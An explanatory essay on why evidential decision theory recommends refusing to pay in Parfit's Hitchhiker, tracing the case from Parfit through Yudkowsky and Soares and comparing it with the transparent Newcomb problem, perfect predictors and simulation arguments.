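# Why evidential decision theory refuses to pay in Parfit's Hitchhiker

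## Parfit's desert case and the rule of choosing by good news (1965 to 1984)

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to do given what one believes and wants. A traveller is dying of thirst in a desert. A driver offers her a lift into town if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. Nothing can force her to pay once she has arrived, but the driver is very good at predicting whether she will, and takes only people expected to pay. The traveller would gladly pay $1,000 to live. Suppose she follows evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value conditional on learning that one has done it. On the usual form of the theory, she will keep the money once she is in town, so the driver, foreseeing this, leaves her to die.

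EDT is, roughly, the rule that you should do whatever would be the best news. People who follow it do very well in Newcomb's problem, the most famous problem in which someone can predict an agent's choices, so it is puzzling that they do badly in Parfit's desert case. The desert case has also changed a good deal since it was first published, and the original version was not about EDT.

### Parfit's version

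Parfit (1984) told the story in *Reasons and Persons* with himself as the traveller. He is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. The only other driver there is a stranger, and he offers this stranger "a great reward" for a lift home. He can't pay on the spot, so he can only promise to pay on arrival. He is also "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies. And he knows that he is "never self-denying", Parfit's term for somebody who never does what he believes will be worse for himself.

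Once the traveller is home, handing over the reward would only make him worse off, so he knows he will not do it. He cannot hide this, and the stranger does not believe his promise. "I am stranded in the desert throughout the night," Parfit writes. In the 1984 version, then, the traveller's character leads to an unpleasant night and nothing worse. Parfit had reworded the passage by the corrected reprint of 1987. The reward is now for a rescue, the stranger leaves the traveller in the desert, and the text no longer mentions a single night. This wording is easier to read as a matter of life and death, though Parfit still doesn't say that it is one.

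Parfit argues that a self-interested traveller cannot decide, there and then, to keep his promise, even though he would do better if he did: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." To make that decision, he must already believe that he will sometimes act against his own interest, and then he is no longer the self-interested person in the story.

Parfit used the example in an argument about what he called the Self-interest Theory, the view that each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that his own life go as well as possible for him. Critics might say that this theory defeats itself, because people who pursue the aim achieve it less well. Parfit set aside cases where this happens through incompetence, such as the thief who keeps getting caught. The traveller, by contrast, does the best thing open to him at every point, and he is harmed by being the kind of person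 who always does so.

An earlier example in the chapter is similar. Kate is a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression, yet she would be even unhappier if she cared less. But she is harming herself only if happiness is what counts. If getting what one most wants is what counts, she may not be, because she most wants her books to be good. The desert case doesn't depend on which of these views is right.

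Parfit did not think the case refuted the Self-interest Theory. Under the theory, people should aim for a good life, which doesn't require them to be never self-denying. If a trustworthy character would serve them better, they should acquire one if they can. Parfit compared this to a doctor advising a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, nobody can blame the advice. But the payment itself is still irrational under the theory, so the traveller should become someone who will act irrationally. Parfit went on to ask whether this implication was damaging for a theory of rationality. The difference between the best character to have and the best act once home has remained central to the argument.

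### From a blush to 99% accuracy

The name "Parfit's Hitchhiker" came later. Yudkowsky (2009) used it in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, though this may not have been its first use. In his version, the traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver, rather than the traveller, makes the offer, and asks for $100 from a cash machine in town. Both are perfectly selfish, and the driver has a rare talent for reading faces, which replaces the blush in Parfit's case.

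Yudkowsky also changed the question, from Parfit's, which was whether a theory of what people should aim at condemns itself, to what the traveller should do under a given rule of choice. He presented the case alongside Newcomb's problem as a difficulty for causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. A month later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he listed it among the problems where followers of both CDT and EDT lose. The LessWrong wiki's entry, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, now introduces it as "a problem for testing decision theories".

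For that purpose the story needs stricter conditions, many of which Greene (2013) supplied in *Rationality and Success*. The traveller must care only about getting out of the desert and keeping her money, not about promises or gratitude. She must be unable to bind herself in advance, for instance with a drug or device that would make her pay, because that would change the choice she faces. The driver must be unable to punish her afterwards. Greene also argued that Parfit's story makes the wrong thing transparent. The driver needs a reliable prediction of whether the traveller will pay, and seeing her beliefs matters only so far as it helps with that. Seeing that she sincerely believes she will pay is of no use if she is likely to change her mind in town.

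The desert case looks less exotic when seen as a matter of prediction. Greene compared it to David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever gets help first has no selfish reason to return it. Both know this, so they harvest alone and lose their crops. Neighbours who know each other well can make this prediction without being able to read faces.

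Greene set the reward at $1,000, valued the rescue at about $1,000,000, and supposed that a traveller who would pay had a 90% chance of rescue, while one who would not had a 10% chance. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) kept these amounts and gave the driver 99% accuracy. It describes her skill as detecting lies, but given Greene's point, accuracy is better understood as the probability that she correctly predicts what the traveller would do in town.

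### Choosing by good news

EDT is older than the desert case. It goes back to Jeffrey (1965), in *The Logic of Decision*, a book with sections headed "Acts as Propositions" and "Preference between News Items", and those two headings give most of the idea. Jeffrey treated an act as a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I take the train". He then scored it by what he called its desirability, which he restated in a later chapter, *Decision*, as

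des A = E(u | A)

Here u is the utility of how things turn out, E is the expectation (the average, weighted by probability), and the upright bar means "given that". So the desirability of A is how well the agent expects things to go, given that A is true. An agent can also prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, though nobody controls the weather, and Jeffrey's formula uses the same method to score sunshine as it does to score taking the train.

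Desirability is also called "news value". As Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, if a proposition can be true in several ways, its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, weighted by how likely each is. For example, how good it is to learn that one has won something in a raffle depends on what the prizes are and how likely one is to have won each. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, sums up the advice of Jeffrey's theory as choosing acts so as to secure evidence that good results will follow.

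The "given that" in the formula is conditioning, which means using Bayes' rule to revise probabilities when a proposition is taken as known. Suppose you think it 60% likely that your neighbours are at home this evening. Their lights are on nine times in ten when they are at home, and one time in ten when they are away, because of a timer. Out of 100 such evenings, they are at home with the lights on for 54 and away with the lights on for 4. If you look and see that the lights are on, that leaves 58 evenings. The neighbours are at home on 54 of them, so your probability rises to about 93%. If you instead saw them waving from the window, that would rule out every evening when they are away, and the probability would be 1.

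Jeffrey himself thought real observation was rarely this simple. He and his wife once ran into the mayor of New York on Broadway and became sure who it was, though they couldn't have written down any particular sense-datum to condition on. He worked out a more general rule for such cases. The desert case doesn't need it, since a traveller standing in town can be certain where she is.

With the agent's observations written in, EDT says:

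choose the act a that maximises E[V | observations, a]

where V is the value of the outcome. This is in substance the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, with the proviso that acts of probability zero do not count. As a procedure it has two steps. The agent conditions on everything she has observed. Then, for each act, she adds the supposition that she does it, works out the expected value, and picks the act with the highest figure.

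An agent who conditions on all her observations before she compares her acts is "updateful", and EDT in its usual form is updateful. Jeffrey's shorter formula is updateful too, although it has no slot for observations. He calls the agent's probabilities "prior", but explains that he means prior to deciding, so they already reflect whatever she has seen by then. The term "updateful" distinguishes her from an agent who looks at the lights next door but still chooses by the probabilities she had before looking.

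CDT judges acts by their effects instead of their value as news. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the thought that a person making a decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. The two approaches usually agree, because an act is mostly good news when it has good effects. They differ when an act is a symptom of something that it does not cause. Jeffrey took his example from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in the 1950s urged people to take seriously the possibility that one gene both inclines its carriers to smoke and gives them cancer. On that hypothesis, quitting does not improve a smoker's health, but it is still good news because people without the gene quit more easily. With Jeffrey's illustrative figures, a smoker's probability of cancer is 9.3% given that she carries on and 2.5% given that she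 quits. This gap counts in favour of quitting under the simple formula but not under CDT.

In his own account of risky choices, Parfit multiplies each benefit by "the chance that the act will produce it". This is causal language, so if the 1984 passage bears on either rule, it bears on CDT.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick brought Newcomb's problem into philosophy in 1969. An agent may take only an opaque box, or take both it and a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

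The agent has seen nothing that tells her what is in the opaque box, so for a follower of EDT everything turns on what her own choice would indicate. If she learns that she takes one box, it is 99% likely that the predictor foresaw this and filled it. If she learns that she takes both, it is 99% likely that the opaque box is empty. The expected values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
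- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box, and people like her nearly always leave with a million.

A follower of CDT objects that the money is already in the box or it isn't. Let q be the probability that it is there. Taking one box then has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Since nothing she does now can change q, she should take both, whatever q is. The predictor usually predicts this and leaves the box empty, so she gets only $1,000.

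The argument for taking one box works even if the predictor is far less accurate than 99%. Jeffrey pointed out that the probability of finding the million only has to be more than 0.001 higher given that you take one box than given that you take both. If the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

Jeffrey's plain 1965 rule recommends one-boxing, and this is the rule people usually mean by EDT. Jeffrey himself did not consistently endorse one-boxing. At times he accepted the case for taking both boxes, and later he doubted that Newcomb's problem was a genuine decision problem at all. He compared it to Escher's staircase, where every step looks fine but the whole is impossible. Some philosophers have also refined EDT so that it recommends taking both boxes.

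The desert case seems to present a follower of that rule with the same choice as Newcomb's problem. The driver is as accurate as the predictor, and she provides something worth $1,000,000 if she foresees that the traveller will give up $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Such high accuracy matters little here. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, notes that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces still poses the problem, so long as the traveller values the change in her chance of survival at more than $1,000. In front of the boxes, a follower of EDT passes up $1,000 because doing so is strong evidence that she will get $1,000,000. One would expect her to pay the driver on reaching town for the same reason.

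## How the refusal is derived (2009 to 2017)

An evidential agent who reaches the city keeps her money. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the now-standard statement of the case in 2017, in which the fare is $1,000, rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. They ask what the traveller should do "in the case where the agent gets to the city".

That last condition is important because it means the traveller already knows she is safe in town when she applies her rule.

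### The sum she does in town

Let reaching town with her money intact count as $0. Paying then leaves her at −$1,000, and death in the desert would have been −$1,000,000. EDT has her condition on what she has observed, and then on each act in turn:

- E[V | town, pay] = −$1,000
- E[V | town, refuse] = $0

So she refuses. The driver's accuracy doesn't appear in either line, which may look like a mistake, since the recommendation in Newcomb's problem depended on the predictor's accuracy. To see why the driver's accuracy is absent here, suppose there are 200 travellers, half of whom would pay on reaching town and half of whom would not (any other split would work as well).

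| | Reach town | Stay in the desert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who would pay | 99 | 1 |
| 100 who would refuse | 1 | 99 |

A traveller who doesn't yet know her fate should hope to be someone who would pay, because 99 in 100 of those people live, compared with 1 in 100 of the others. But a traveller already in town can rule out the whole right-hand column. That leaves 99 people who pay and one who refuses, all alive. The only difference between them that matters to her is that those who pay are each $1,000 poorer.

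Once a proposition has probability 1, conditioning on anything with nonzero probability leaves it at 1. If you have seen your neighbours waving from their window, you learn nothing more about whether they are at home by checking for their car. Similarly, paying would have been excellent evidence of rescue for someone still unsure of it, but the traveller in town is already certain of having been rescued.

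By refusing, the traveller learns that the driver has made one of her rare mistakes. This is bad news for the driver, but the traveller doesn't mind, since in this story she cares only about her own life and money.

The Arbital entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* says that the traveller can already see where she is, so paying would not bring "any further good news about my being in the city". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, to someone already in the city, news of having paid is bad news because it means being $1,000 poorer. The argument needs both points, because even a little good news about her survival could outweigh the $1,000. Given the value she puts on her life, a rise of just over a tenth of a percentage point in her chance of being alive would be enough.

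A follower of CDT also refuses, but for a simpler reason. Nothing she does in town can put her back in the desert, so paying would only cost her $1,000. She would reason the same way in Newcomb's problem, even though she can't see what is in the opaque box. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box in that problem, so her refusal to pay in town depends on her having seen that she is safe.

### How this leaves her in the desert

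Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the traveller is clever enough to know that she would keep her money once in town. When the driver asks whether she will pay, the honest answer is therefore no. If she says yes, the driver detects the lie and leaves without her. So she never reaches town with the chance to keep her money unless the driver makes a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Hintze (2014) for this result.

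EDT tells the traveller to lie and say that she will pay. The driver takes only people she expects to pay, so if the traveller admits that she won't, the driver will leave her to die, which is worth −$1,000,000. If she lies, there is a 99% chance that the driver leaves her to die anyway and a 1% chance that the driver misreads her, in which case she gets to town and keeps the money. Lying is therefore worth −$990,000, which is $10,000 better than telling the truth.

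If the driver can only detect lies, a traveller who has never thought about what she would do in town might pass the test because she sincerely believes that she would pay. Once in town, she would work out whether to pay for the first time and keep her money. The Arbital entry avoids this problem by letting the driver watch her face while asking follow-up questions, such as whether she has really thought it through. The problem also doesn't arise if the driver predicts the payment itself, because then it doesn't matter whether the traveller can foresee her own refusal.

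The agent cannot decide in the desert to pay. Parfit's explanation was that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do, and the same holds here. Under EDT, an agent assesses each choice when it comes up, using what she knows at that point. She would hand over the money in town, so the calculation she makes there determines whether she pays. By then, her resolution in the desert is a fact about her past, and it doesn't change the expected value of paying or of refusing. It would count only if she could bind herself to it, and the standard case rules this out.

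### The same formula before the news

Now compare the two policies, paying on arrival and refusing on arrival, from the point of view of someone who doesn't yet know whether the driver will take her. With 99% accuracy, the expected values are:

- Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Paying is better by $979,010. A traveller who would pay is 98 percentage points more likely to live, which is worth $980,000 to her, but she also has a 99% chance of having to pay the $1,000 fare, which costs her $990 on average. Once she is in town, her survival is no longer in question, so only the fare is left in the comparison.

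The driver needn't be anything like this good for paying to be the better policy. If her accuracy is p, paying is worth −$1,000p − $1,000,000(1 − p) and refusing is worth −$1,000,000p. Paying comes out ahead when p is above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. The threshold is slightly lower than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes one box there gives up the $1,000 whatever the predictor has done, whereas a traveller who would pay is spared the fare if the driver leaves her behind. With a driver who is right only 60% of the time, the two policies are worth −$400,600 and −$600,000. The figures in town are still −$1,000 and $0, as they would be at any accuracy short of perfection. (With a driver who never errs, the supposition that she is in town and refuses has probability zero, and the formula gives it no value.)

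The comparison of policies uses the same kind of expectation as before, but leaves out the observation. So EDT itself favours paying if the traveller has to decide before she learns whether she has been rescued. Suppose the driver has studied the traveller's face and decided whether to rescue her, and the traveller then faints. She wakes in the dark, unable to tell whether she is in the car or still on the sand. She must choose now, on her phone, whether to send the driver $1,000 if she turns out to be safe, and this choice is what the driver was trying to predict. Choosing to pay is strong evidence that she is in the car, so a follower of EDT chooses to pay.

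The follower of EDT says yes, although the driver has already decided and she can't affect that decision. A follower of CDT would say no for that reason. If q is the probability that she is in the car, saying yes has an expected cost of $1,000 × q and gains her nothing. Then the lights come on, and both of them can see the inside of the car. If the follower of EDT could now change her answer, she would change it to no and keep her money, although the driver, the fare and the rule she follows have not changed.

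### Seeing into the boxes

A variant of Newcomb's problem isolates this effect of the observation. Gibbard and Harper described it in a paper first published in 1978. In the passage, which Greene quotes in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), the subject takes the contents of the opaque box first, learns what they are, and then chooses whether to take the thousand dollars as well. Yudkowsky and Soares credit their own version to Drescher (2006). Both boxes are transparent in their version, so the problem has become known as the transparent Newcomb problem. "Transparent" here describes the boxes, but Greene notes that Parfit and some others used the word for an agent whom others can predict.

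In this version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind upon seeing both boxes full. Without the words "upon seeing both boxes full", the rule could be ambiguous. Suppose an agent would leave the $1,000 if she saw that the large box was full and take it if she saw that it was empty. Either prediction would then come true, because the prediction determines what the agent sees. The added words give the predictor a definite question to answer, just as the driver has to work out what the traveller would do if she were in town.

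Yudkowsky and Soares model the change from the ordinary problem by adding a single variable, which stands for what the agent sees in the large box. Their follower of EDT, whom they call Eve, conditions on seeing it full before she compares her acts:

- E[V | full, both boxes] = $1,001,000
- E[V | full, one box] = $1,000,000

So Eve takes both boxes to gain an extra $1,000, the same amount the traveller keeps by refusing to pay once in town. If the large box were opaque, she would take only that box. The predictor can foresee that she will take both when she can see inside, so she will nearly always find the large box empty and go home with $1,000.

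Yudkowsky and Soares describe leaving the $1,000 here as "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver, and the payoffs bear this out.

| Desert case | Value | Transparent Newcomb problem | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In town, refuses | $0 | Full box, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| In town, pays | −$1,000 | Full box, takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Empty box, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

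Every value on the right is $1,001,000 higher than the one on the left, and adding the same sum to every outcome doesn't change which choice is best. With a 99% accurate predictor, the policy of leaving the $1,000 upon seeing a full box is worth $990,010 in advance and the policy of taking it is worth $11,000, so the gap is again $979,010. The match assumes that an agent who sees an empty box takes the $1,000. Such an agent could walk away from it, whereas a traveller left in the desert has no choice to make, but no theory under discussion recommends walking away.

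*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also treats the two games as equivalent, because in both the agent learns the prediction before she acts. The traveller learns what the driver predicted from the fact that she is in town. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) likewise uses the transparent version to show how observations should change an agent's beliefs. By contrast, in the formal treatment given by *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), EDT takes one box even when both are transparent. That model must differ somewhere from the set-up above, where EDT has to favour taking both boxes once the contents of the box and the act are both given, and both acts are possible.

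If the problems are equivalent, many people's intuitions about them are inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the most common view is that it is rational to take both transparent boxes, yet many people think the traveller should pay. They suggest that the framing may be responsible, because the vivid image in one story is of money left in a box and in the other it is of dying in the desert. The desert case also has a moral side, since a traveller who keeps her money betrays someone who saved her life. This seems to me a good reason to be wary of intuitions about the desert case in particular, because someone who feels sure that the traveller should pay may be reacting to the broken promise, which we are meant to ignore.

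### Acts after the observation, or policies before it

Three years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had given a more general diagnosis in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They distinguish two ways of choosing. An agent can take her observation as given and look for the best act, which they say is how both CDT and EDT work. Or she can look for the best policy, a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make, and then do what it assigns to the observation she has made. Agents who choose in the second way are updateless, because they pick a policy before they update on what they see. Soares and Fallenstein trace this feature to the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

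Their example is a blackmail problem rather than the desert case, and the better policy in it is to refuse to pay. A researcher can plant a computer virus that will cost both himself and a wealthy trading program at least $150 million, unless the program sends him $100 million within a day. He can predict the program perfectly, and he plants the virus only if he is quite sure that it will pay. Once the virus is in place, paying is cheaper, so a program that follows CDT pays. The researcher therefore plants the virus. A program whose policy was to refuse would never have received the demand. In the desert, the agent who pays does better, but in both cases the agent's best response to what she observes makes her less likely to observe something good.

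The abstract in *New report* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, calls the second method "strategy selection". The later text calls it "policy selection", but the idea appears to be the same.

For most decisions the two methods agree, and it is possible to say exactly when they come apart. The expected value of a policy is a sum over the observations the agent might make:

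EV(policy) = Σ P(observation | policy) × E[V | observation, the act the policy assigns to it]

If the probabilities of the observations don't depend on the policy, the agent can maximise the whole sum by choosing the best act for each observation separately, which is what an updateful agent does. For example, what you would do on seeing your neighbours' lights doesn't affect whether they switch them on, so you lose nothing by looking first and choosing afterwards. The driver breaks this condition, because the probability that the traveller will see the town is 99% if her policy is to pay and 1% if it is to refuse. Once she is in town, an updateful traveller compares only the second factor, the value of each act there, and ignores the first, the probability of seeing the town.

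Soares and Fallenstein conclude that agents who select policies do better whenever the two methods disagree, because such an agent can always choose the policy of acting on her observations as an updateful agent would, while an updateful agent can't always imitate her. This is true if "better" means better on average, by the probabilities the agent had before she observed anything, but she may still do worse in some situations. A traveller who reaches town and pays is $1,000 worse off than one who reaches town and doesn't. The policy of paying is better on average only because it makes a traveller more likely to reach town.

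## Cases in which the traveller pays after all (from 2018)

The calculation in town assumes both that the traveller can suppose she refuses and that she is certain she is really in town. A driver with unusual enough powers can make either assumption false, and evidential decision theory then recommends paying.

### A driver who never errs

Suppose that before she meets the driver, the traveller gives probability q to being someone who would pay. Let p be the driver's accuracy. By Bayes' rule, once she is in town the probability that she will refuse is

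P(refuse | town) = (1 − q)(1 − p) / [(1 − q)(1 − p) + qp]

The numerator covers refusers whom the driver took by mistake, and the denominator covers everyone the driver took. If q is 0.5, the figures are:

| Driver's accuracy | Probability of refusing, given town | Value of refusing | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | $0 | −$1,000 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | $0 | −$1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | undefined | −$1,000 |

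In the first two rows she refuses, however unlikely her refusal was beforehand. In the last row she can't suppose that she refuses, since nobody who would refuse ever reaches town. Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT in a way that excludes any act with probability zero, so paying is the only act left, and she pays. This result follows from their definition, but they don't state it about the desert case.

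A follower of CDT would still refuse, because she considers what refusing would cause and doesn't need to condition on refusing. An infallible driver therefore leaves her in the desert but rescues a follower of EDT.

There is an exception when the traveller is certain from the start that she would refuse and the driver is infallible. In that case q and the denominator are both 0. Being in town has probability zero, so she can't condition on it, and if she somehow found herself there, she couldn't use the formula to decide whether to pay.

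This is a weak way to rescue her. If the driver makes one mistake in a billion, refusing has a value again, which is $0. The traveller also has to be certain that the driver is infallible, and no run of correct predictions could show that. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, leaves perfect predictors out of his analysis of Newcomb's problem partly for this reason. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Perfect Predictor* suggests thinking of a predictor who has the agent's source code and knows what input the agent will receive. The entry concedes that a machine error or a hacker could still spoil the prediction, but treats such a predictor as close enough to perfect to be a good abstraction. It isn't close enough for a follower of EDT in town, because the smallest chance of error reverses her choice.

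Even if the driver is infallible, whether the traveller pays depends on the convention used for the value of refusing, which is undefined in that case. Refusing is worth $0 at every accuracy below 100%, so one could reasonably set its value to $0 at 100% too, and she would then refuse.

### Being certain that one will pay

The driver needn't be infallible if the traveller is certain enough that she will pay. If she is completely certain (q = 1), the numerator is zero even if the driver is right only 60% of the time, so she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn (1977) with the general point that, given extreme priors, a follower of EDT can end up doing anything, whatever else she knows. In their example, an agent must choose between $1 and $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. She can't condition on taking the $100, so she takes the $1, as she expected.

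The traveller's certainty happens to save her life, but it doesn't come from EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Joyce's 2007 complaint about such defences, which is that we can't call an agent's theory the correct account of rational choice if she does well only when somebody else works out the best act and convinces her that she will choose it.

The standard defence of EDT is that nobody should be completely certain of her own acts, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. In the desert case, a traveller who admits this possibility can condition on refusing, so she normally refuses again. One odd exception adapts a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an agent who has been struck by a ray needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose the check-up costs $5,000 instead, and the traveller is so sure she will pay the driver that only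 a ray could make her refuse. Refusing would then be evidence that she faces a $5,000 bill, so she pays the $1,000, even to a fallible driver.

Soares and Fallenstein object to this sort of reasoning because supposing that an agent does something can provide information about what might make her do it, and that information may be irrelevant to whether the act is a good idea. They add that making the agent somewhat uncertain about her own acts only partly repairs EDT and seems unsatisfactory. Here the irrelevant information leads the traveller to the better policy by luck. In the choice between $1 and $100, the same fear of a hospital bill keeps the agent from taking the larger sum.

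### What an infallible driver can be predicting

It is also unclear what an infallible driver would be predicting. Leong (2018) observed in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* that people on LessWrong largely agree that one ought to pay such a driver, although the problem is surprisingly hard to define. The driver is supposed to predict what the traveller would do in town. But if the traveller never pays, an infallible driver never takes her there, so "she is in town" contradicts the description of the case. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so it follows both that she pays and that she doesn't.

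The difficulty disappears if the driver sometimes errs. Leong imagines a number drawn at random from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver takes the traveller whether or not she would pay. Otherwise, the driver predicts perfectly. Even when the number is 120, we can easily imagine that it had been 1 and ask what a traveller who never pays would have done on arrival.

One could therefore treat every infallible driver as if she had a tiny chance of error. Leong worries that people may reasonably want to act differently towards a perfect predictor and a nearly perfect one. Under EDT the traveller does so, paying one and refusing to pay the other. Another proposal is that the driver predicts whether the traveller could coherently be in town, but Leong doubts that anyone can meaningfully commit to an act in an impossible situation.

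Leong's own solution is to ask about inputs instead of situations. The traveller's decision procedure receives information, such as the terms of the offer, the meeting in the desert and the sight of the town, and produces an act. What it would do with that information is a well-defined question, even if the information could never be true of her, and the driver's prediction is the answer. A follower of CDT who receives the input "town" keeps her money, so the driver leaves her. A follower of EDT leaves out acts of probability zero, so she pays unless she is already certain that she would refuse, and the driver takes her. If she is certain, EDT produces no act from this input. A real person would still do something, even if she only stood there, but the driver couldn't work out what from the theory alone.

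Some replies to the post questioned whether impossible situations are so hard to reason about. One argument was that an agent in an impossible situation may be unable to tell that it is impossible. If she always infers that her situation must be possible because she is in it, she will reason wrongly in the impossible cases, and this can matter when someone in a real desert asks what she would do in them. The follower of EDT who pays an infallible driver benefits from the same inference, since she concludes from being in town that she can't be someone who refuses.

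Another reply was that there are no impossible situations to consider, only worlds in which the traveller pays and lives and worlds in which she tries to trick the driver and dies, and she finds out which sort she is in. EDT treats the problem in a similar way. Leong answered that this still leaves open what the driver predicts about someone who never pays. In an update to the post, Leong recognised that updateless decision theory already used a very similar method, in which policies cover even observations the agent could never make.

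### A traveller who may be the driver's model

The traveller might also be unsure whether she is in town. Suppose the driver predicts what the traveller will do by imagining her there, in such detail that the imagined traveller is conscious, sees the cash machine and wonders whether to use it. Anyone having this experience can't tell whether she is the real traveller or the imagined one.

Let s be the probability that she is the model, given that she refuses. Assume that the model's choice settles whether the driver takes the real traveller, that the real traveller pays if the model does, and that the model cares what happens to her. The values are now:

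- Pay: −$1,000
- Refuse: s × (−$1,000,000) + (1 − s) × $0

Paying is better once s is above 0.001, and s is likely to be far higher than that. Suppose again that there are 200 travellers, half of whom would pay, and that the driver models each of them once, with 99% accuracy. A hundred of the models refuse, but only one real traveller reaches town and refuses. So someone who seems to be in town and refuses has a 100 in 101 chance of being a model, and refusing is worth about −$990,000. If the traveller thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that the driver models people this way, the same count still makes s about 9%. The driver's accuracy drops out of the standard calculation, but it matters a lot here, because an accurate driver leaves almost all real refusers in the desert.

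Neal analyses the same possibility in Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. If the agent is equally likely to be real or simulated, taking one box is better by $499,500 under CDT, because a simulated agent's choice to take one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the same figure. The simulation changes only CDT's recommendation here, since EDT already recommends taking one box, whereas in Parfit's Hitchhiker it changes what both theories recommend.

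Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor with 75% accuracy, and model her as tossing a coin, then simulating the agent on tails and guessing at random on heads. The agent's probability of being the simulation is then 1/4 on one view and 1/3 on another. The disagreement hardly matters for the traveller, since both figures are far above 0.001.

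If the driver runs several models, it may be best not to pay every time. Neal supposes that a predictor runs three simulations of an agent who chooses at random, and predicts the majority choice. The best plan is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which gains the agent eight cents on average. The result is almost the same in the desert. The traveller should refuse about one time in 6,000, since a single refusal among three models doesn't change the majority.

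But a traveller who thinks she may be the model no longer knows that she is safe. She is in much the same position as the traveller who woke in the dark, who also pays if she follows EDT. So this isn't a case in which a traveller who follows EDT pays while knowing she has been rescued. Neal accepts that one could similarly say that an agent who may be a simulation isn't facing the standard version of Newcomb's problem.

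She must also care about the real traveller. If she cares only about herself, and the model will stop existing whatever it chooses, then only the possibility that she is real should affect her decision. If she is real, she is safe, so she refuses. Neal finds this indifference bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who doesn't care about a person so like her would have no reason to care about her own future self. However, her future self will inherit her memories and money, while the real traveller inherits nothing from the model. Concern for the real traveller is an extra assumption, because the standard case includes only the traveller's concern for her own life and money.

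A more basic objection is that the driver may not need a model of this kind. Yudkowsky's driver reads faces. A traveller who has worked out that she won't pay may show it in her face, and the driver can notice this without imagining anyone at a cash machine. Neal does argue that 99.99% accuracy would require a simulation, because a person's choice may depend on whether a memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks. But he also describes a predictor who is right 80% of the time and may be using only church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and the driver doesn't need to be nearly that accurate. A simulation would also have to include the traveller's surroundings. Neal limits these by putting his agents in a room cut off from the outside world, but the driver would have to simulate a whole town.

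Cooper and colleagues offer a possible answer. Something may count as a copy of an agent just because it behaves or functions as she does. If so, perhaps she should identify with an accurate prediction of her act even if nobody has simulated her. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, this would mean that the traveller might be the driver's hunch about whether she will pay. That is hard to believe if the hunch is based on a blush, because such a hunch doesn't involve seeing the town or weighing whether to pay. If the driver has only read her face, the traveller has little reason to doubt that she is in town, so under EDT she should keep her money.

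## Whether the refusal counts against the theory (2017 to 2026)

A traveller who follows evidential decision theory keeps her money once she reaches town, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a fault in the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is, and their arguments appeal to precommitment, information and utility. They make these arguments about the transparent Newcomb problem, but the arguments also apply to Parfit's Hitchhiker because the payoffs match. They recommend replacing evidential decision theory with functional decision theory (FDT), under which the traveller pays the driver. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever somebody runs or predicts that procedure.

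### Paying to be bound

Suppose somebody in the desert is selling a contract that makes the signer forfeit $1,001 if she reaches town and doesn't pay her driver. Refusing would then cost a dollar more than paying, so a follower of EDT would pay, and the driver could foresee this. The policy of paying is worth $979,010 more than the policy of refusing, so she should be willing to spend up to that amount on the contract.

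Yudkowsky and Soares ask why the traveller should need to bind herself to paying. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one were bound. Binding takes foresight and often money, and a binding contract may not be available. They also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. EDT fails this test in the desert, because a traveller who follows it would, if she could, turn herself into someone who ignores it in town.

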